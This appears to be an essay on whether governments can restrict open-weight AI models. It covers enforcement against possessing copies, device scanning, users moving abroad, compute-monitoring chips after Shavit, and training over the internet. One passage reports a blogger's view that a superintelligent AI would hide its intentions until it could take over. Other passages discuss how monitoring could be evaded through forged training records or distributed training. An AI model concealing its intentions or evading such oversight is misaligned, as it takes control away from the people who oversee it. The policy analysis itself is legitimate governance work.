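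Music files can be copied freely, and between 2003 and 2008 the American record industry took legal action against roughly 35,000 people for sharing them. Its investigators found these people without searching their computers, by joining file-sharing networks and noting the internet addresses of those offering songs. The industry then went to court to make internet providers name the subscribers. This kind of customer-level enforcement would work against people who share a banned model through BitTorrent, but it would miss anyone who only keeps a copy. The legal campaign didn't end music piracy, and cheap legal streaming probably did more to reduce it. Closed models could similarly draw most users away from banned ones, but not someone who wants exactly the ability that closed models refuse to provide.

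Child sexual abuse material is the closest comparison, because in many countries mere possession is a crime. Enforcement often starts with companies, which check uploaded pictures against digital fingerprints of known images and report the matches. The American clearing house for these reports received about 36 million in 2023. Police then obtain warrants and seize suspects' devices. This leads to many convictions, but the number of reports suggests that the material still circulates widely.

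The method also depends on people uploading the pictures somewhere, and a person who runs a model on a disconnected computer uploads nothing. Hardly anyone defends possessing abuse images, but hospitals, universities and businesses use open models for ordinary work. A law against possessing a popular model would immediately make many of these organizations offenders unless it gave them time to delete it.

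### Scanning people's devices

Companies and governments have tried to move the search for abuse images onto people's own devices. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers objected that governments could press Apple to add other material to the list. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

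The European Commission went further in May 2022, proposing a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read such messages, so in practice the services would have had to scan on those devices. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. Device scanning has met fierce resistance even when used against a crime that almost everybody wants to stop.

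Weights would be easier to find than photographs in one respect, because a 35 GB file stands out. Scanning only enormous files would also reveal less about a person's private life than scanning pictures. But an exact fingerprint stops matching as soon as someone changes a single number in the file, and fine-tuning can change billions, so a scanner would have to recognise modified versions too. Owners could also encrypt the file or keep it on an old computer without a scanner, and the people the ban is meant to stop have the most reason to do so. To catch them, a government would have to put a scanner on every computer and forbid people to remove it. Howard's conclusion therefore holds for this task if the aim is to eliminate every copy.

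### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Another objection is that restriction makes the danger harder to see. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. Activity that someone can now at least partly audit would move to places that hardly anyone monitors.

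The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and none of the three examples here measures what people did after a government restricted weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up. The case shows that people evade hardware controls and that authorities catch some of them, but it doesn't show how many people gave up. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those were company rules about public chatbots, with a much smaller penalty than a criminal ban would carry. Finally, Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, which shows how popular open models are when nobody restricts them.

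In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and failed, in part because code is so easy to copy. Gomes thinks that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, which seems right for a model that fits on a gaming computer. But encryption software ran on almost any computer, whereas a model that needs 1,400 GB of memory can run only on expensive hardware, which makes it somewhat like a centrifuge.

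For the largest models, the more plausible worry is that users will move abroad. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own AI systems, so customers that American cloud companies turn away might rent the model from a foreign provider. American regulators would then see less of how the model is used. Whether the public would be less safe depends on how many users move abroad and how many stop using the model, and there are no figures for either.

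Gomes claims that displacement may offset what restrictions achieve, not that restrictions always backfire. Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips so that the most capable models run only on hardware that can prove it is running an authorised copy. Gomes acknowledges that governments could abuse these controls for surveillance, and that older chips would stay outside the system for years. Copies already in circulation could keep running on those older chips.

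### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, would put off the whole question of restricting open-weight AI. He argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that the public hates to prepare for disasters but loves to react to them. He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only where the first serious harm would come too late for people to respond. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't think the same of crime with open models, because he expects that if criminals use them to cause billions of dollars of damage by hacking, "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI".

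Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of incidents by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack at the earlier stage would kill a few people and bring on the ban. He admits that there might be no attack in between, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. But he thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention.

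Alexander doesn't explain how the ban would reach copies that people had already downloaded, and by then there would be more of them. On his assumptions, this matters less than it seems, because the models in circulation would be the ones that double the danger, and the ban would only have to stop the publication of the ones that multiply it by a thousand. But Ansari describes how users get more out of an existing model without further training, by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to software tools. So a copy that seemed tolerable when the ban came might later become much more dangerous.

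Waiting may also make invasive enforcement more likely. If the public overreacts after an attack, as Alexander expects, a government will be under pressure to act against the model the attackers used, as well as future models. If that model is small enough to run at home, taking it off websites won't satisfy the public, and searching people's computers may look reasonable to voters who would have rejected it a year earlier.

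## Preventing the training of a replacement model

Even if a government keeps a dangerous model off the internet entirely, another developer can still train an equally capable one and publish it. The ban will then only have delayed public access to that capability.

### How soon an equal model appears

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were months behind closed models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each major open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

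Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, one of the abilities that governments fear most, than in general ability. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, and his colleagues at Epoch AI repeated the finding in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a lag of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

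These figures show how quickly open developers match closed ones, which isn't quite the same as how long a ban would set users back. If a government had somehow stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, people could still have downloaded Ergo, which is about three months behind it on Raschka's measure. Banning the best open model would therefore have set its users back by about three months at most. An American ban that bound only American developers would not have set them back at all, since the leading open model is Chinese.

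In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos irrelevant. That goes a little too far, because software companies can repair many vulnerabilities in half a year. But a government that wants a delay of years rather than months has to stop other developers from training an equivalent model.

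### Shavit's design for monitoring chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of data-centre chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), Yonadav Shavit, the Harvard researcher whom Howard quotes, worked out how governments could take advantage of this to check that nobody was using large numbers of these chips to break rules on training. His precedent was the inspection of nuclear plants, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb.

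While a model trains, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. Under this design, the chip's built-in software copies that part to the owner's storage at random moments and records a hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in fake weights just before each copy.

An inspector can learn very little from a fingerprint alone, so the developer must also keep a record of each training run, with its data, its settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Inspectors check that the recorded training produces the fingerprinted weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat a few short stretches and see whether one saved version turns into the next.

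Finally, governments track the chips from the factory to each owner, so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips in person to confirm that the registered owners still have them and haven't tampered with them.

The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction *q* of the chips carries evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that *s* random inspections find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. If a company with 1,000 chips secretly used ten of them for a year to train a model the size of GPT-3, Shavit calculates that 243 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of catching it. A run of about 10^25 operations would use 314 of the chips, and seven inspections would be enough for the same chance.

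Shavit also estimated that it would take about 232 inspectors to detect a run of that larger size anywhere in the world within a month of its end. He assumed a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world's stock of chips in December 2025 was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), or about half of the 30 million that Shavit assumed.

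Much of this doesn't exist yet. Shavit left open how to detect a forged training record, and researchers had already fooled the methods available to him. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that meters built into chips still lacked working prototypes in April 2026, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

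### What inspectors would learn

Under Shavit's design, inspectors would know who owns each chip. They could find out how much computation went into a model, whether its training data included, say, code for cyberattacks, and how well it does on tests of dangerous abilities.

Inspectors could check a training run without seeing the data or the weights. The developer first hands over only hashes of its records. Later it loads the real files onto an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. Programs agreed on in advance run on those computers to check that the files match the hashes and that the training run obeyed the rules, and the inspectors receive the result.

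Nearly all of this enforcement falls on companies, but it covers more than the giant training runs it is meant to catch. A fragment of weights doesn't show how big the run was, so the owner of an inspected chip must keep records of small experiments too. If the chip belongs to a cloud company, those records describe a customer's work. Shavit would exempt some chips used for other kinds of computing, such as climate modelling, and the few data-centre chips that individuals buy. He leaves out personal computers altogether.

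### What Shavit said about personal computers

That exemption makes Howard's use of the paper rather odd. Howard quotes Shavit calling the policing of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", in a sentence about exhaustively enforcing "such rules". The quotation comes just after a passage in Howard's essay about rules on developing advanced systems, so a reader will assume that "such rules" are limits on training large models.

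In the original, the rules are laws against misusing small models and copies of illegally trained large ones. Shavit has just acknowledged that people can do serious harm with small models, which they can train on a few gaming cards, and that once someone has trained a large model illegally, others can copy and run it undetected. He says that preventing the spread of these models is beyond the scope of his paper, and he turns to the training of the most dangerous models because it can be controlled without going into people's homes.

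The quotation therefore supports Howard on copied models, but it doesn't show that compute monitoring requires surveillance of homes. That conclusion depends on his separate premise that people can train large models on home computers connected over the internet, which would make Shavit's exemption unworkable.

Shavit anticipated this objection. In an appendix, he mentions early experiments in which training on consumer chips worked but was substantially slower and more expensive. If criminals could ever train this way at scale, he suggests, regulators might search for undeclared data centres or control the high-capacity switches that connect chips. They might also fit monitoring to consumer chips where they can find them, which is close to what Howard fears.

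### Can home computers train a leading model?

Several groups have trained models over the internet since Howard wrote, so there is now some evidence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two cases. A large company might link several of its own data centres, which a regulator can find fairly easily, or a community of strangers might pool its machines. Howard's argument depends on the second case.

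The largest training run over ordinary internet connections, by its makers' account in March 2026, produced a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the training took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with the right hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, with up to 20 contributing at a time. The machines spent about 94.5% of their time computing, so the internet connections hardly slowed them down.

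This shows that a model of respectable size can be trained without one big data centre. But the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips rather than gaming cards, so a full round used 160 or more. Shavit's register would include such chips, and he meant his system to cover runs split between sites. The participants also exchanged results through storage at Cloudflare, an American company that a regulator could approach without visiting any participant.

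The model was also far from the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, an exam in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The model did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. So the best model trained by strangers over the internet was more than two and a half years behind the frontier, while the best open models from ordinary data centres were a few months behind.

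Most of that gap comes from computing power. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4, and Covenant-72B did little to change that. A method closer to Howard's picture splits a model into parts small enough for consumer graphics cards. The company Pluralis has used it to train a model on a volunteer network, but that model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

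Howard could answer that nobody has yet recruited gamers on the scale of Folding@home, the volunteer project he cites. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. But by Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, splitting the training across 10,000 separate machines would take six times as much computation for the same result, which would reduce the useful total to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. A campaign to recruit that many volunteers would also be very hard to keep secret.

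The evidence so far is against Howard's reply for leading models, but the reply is stronger for models a few years behind. Training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year in scale, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to catch up this decade, but concludes that such projects limit which models a regulator can control through large data centres. Models small enough for volunteers to train will escape that control.

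### A threshold that has to keep falling

The models that escape will also become more capable, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log *r* years, or about 2.1 years when *r* = 3. At that rate, a government that now controls the ability by monitoring training runs above 10^25 operations would have to monitor runs above 10^24 by early 2029.

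The threefold annual gain is an assumption, and some projects have moved faster. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin, which develops its models in public, achieved a gain of 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice over its earlier recipe after about a year's work. If everyone gained 3.6 times every year, the threshold would have to fall tenfold in 1.8 years. But this was one project's improvement on its own starting point, so it is weak evidence for a rate across the field.

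A lower threshold would affect small developers such as Marin, which has ten full-time staff. In August 2026 Marin began training a model that uses 23 billion parameters at each step, on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. That is below a threshold of 10^25 but above one of 10^24. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would also make inspection harder, because a run one tenth the size leaves evidence on one tenth as many chips. The number of inspectors needed would rise from Shavit's 232 to more than 2,000.

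If the trend continued long enough, people could train a replacement model at home. A gaming card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the number of operations needed to train a given ability fell threefold each year, one that now takes 10^25 operations could be trained on that card within a year, starting a little over seven years from now. This may never happen, since a model small enough for the card may be unable to learn the ability. But Howard's conclusion is much harder to dismiss over that period than it is for 2026.

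Shavit accepts that regulators may have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, but argues that society most needs time to adapt to the newest abilities, which will probably keep appearing first in very large training runs. This argument works if a rule is meant to slow down frontier development. In that case the threshold can even rise, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's from 10^25 to 10^26. The argument doesn't work if a rule is meant to keep one particular ability, such as help with designing a virus, out of public hands for good, because that ability stays just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to develop.

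### Rules on chips, clusters and cloud customers

The rules governments have adopted are much milder than Shavit's design. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Enforcement is at the company level and relies on trust, because regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

The United States tried to go further in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This customer-level enforcement was quite broad, since it wasn't limited to customers who train AI. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one cloud company can split the work among several others. A narrower alternative would have the companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears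 a threshold, without looking at anyone's data or code. The state would then learn about only a few very large customers.

American export controls have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. They bind the companies that make and sell the chips, but Ansari notes that they provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, or to stop a barred company from renting the same computing power from a cloud service. To close those gaps, a government would have to track chip buyers, who are mostly data-centre operators, as well as cloud customers.

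Monitoring cloud companies and clusters works best when the computing is concentrated. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that developers could undermine rules based on cluster size by spreading out their training, and calls for stricter registration.

Rahman considers a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues in 2025 the most restrictive proposal in the literature. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Training Marin's new model would be illegal, and training Covenant-72B would require monitoring. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so the register would include many university departments and small companies. People with gaming computers would be exempt because they would need dozens of top graphics cards to reach the limit. But if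 the limit had to fall tenfold to keep up with better training methods, it would be fewer than two H100s, and a hobbyist with several good graphics cards in one machine might have to register it.
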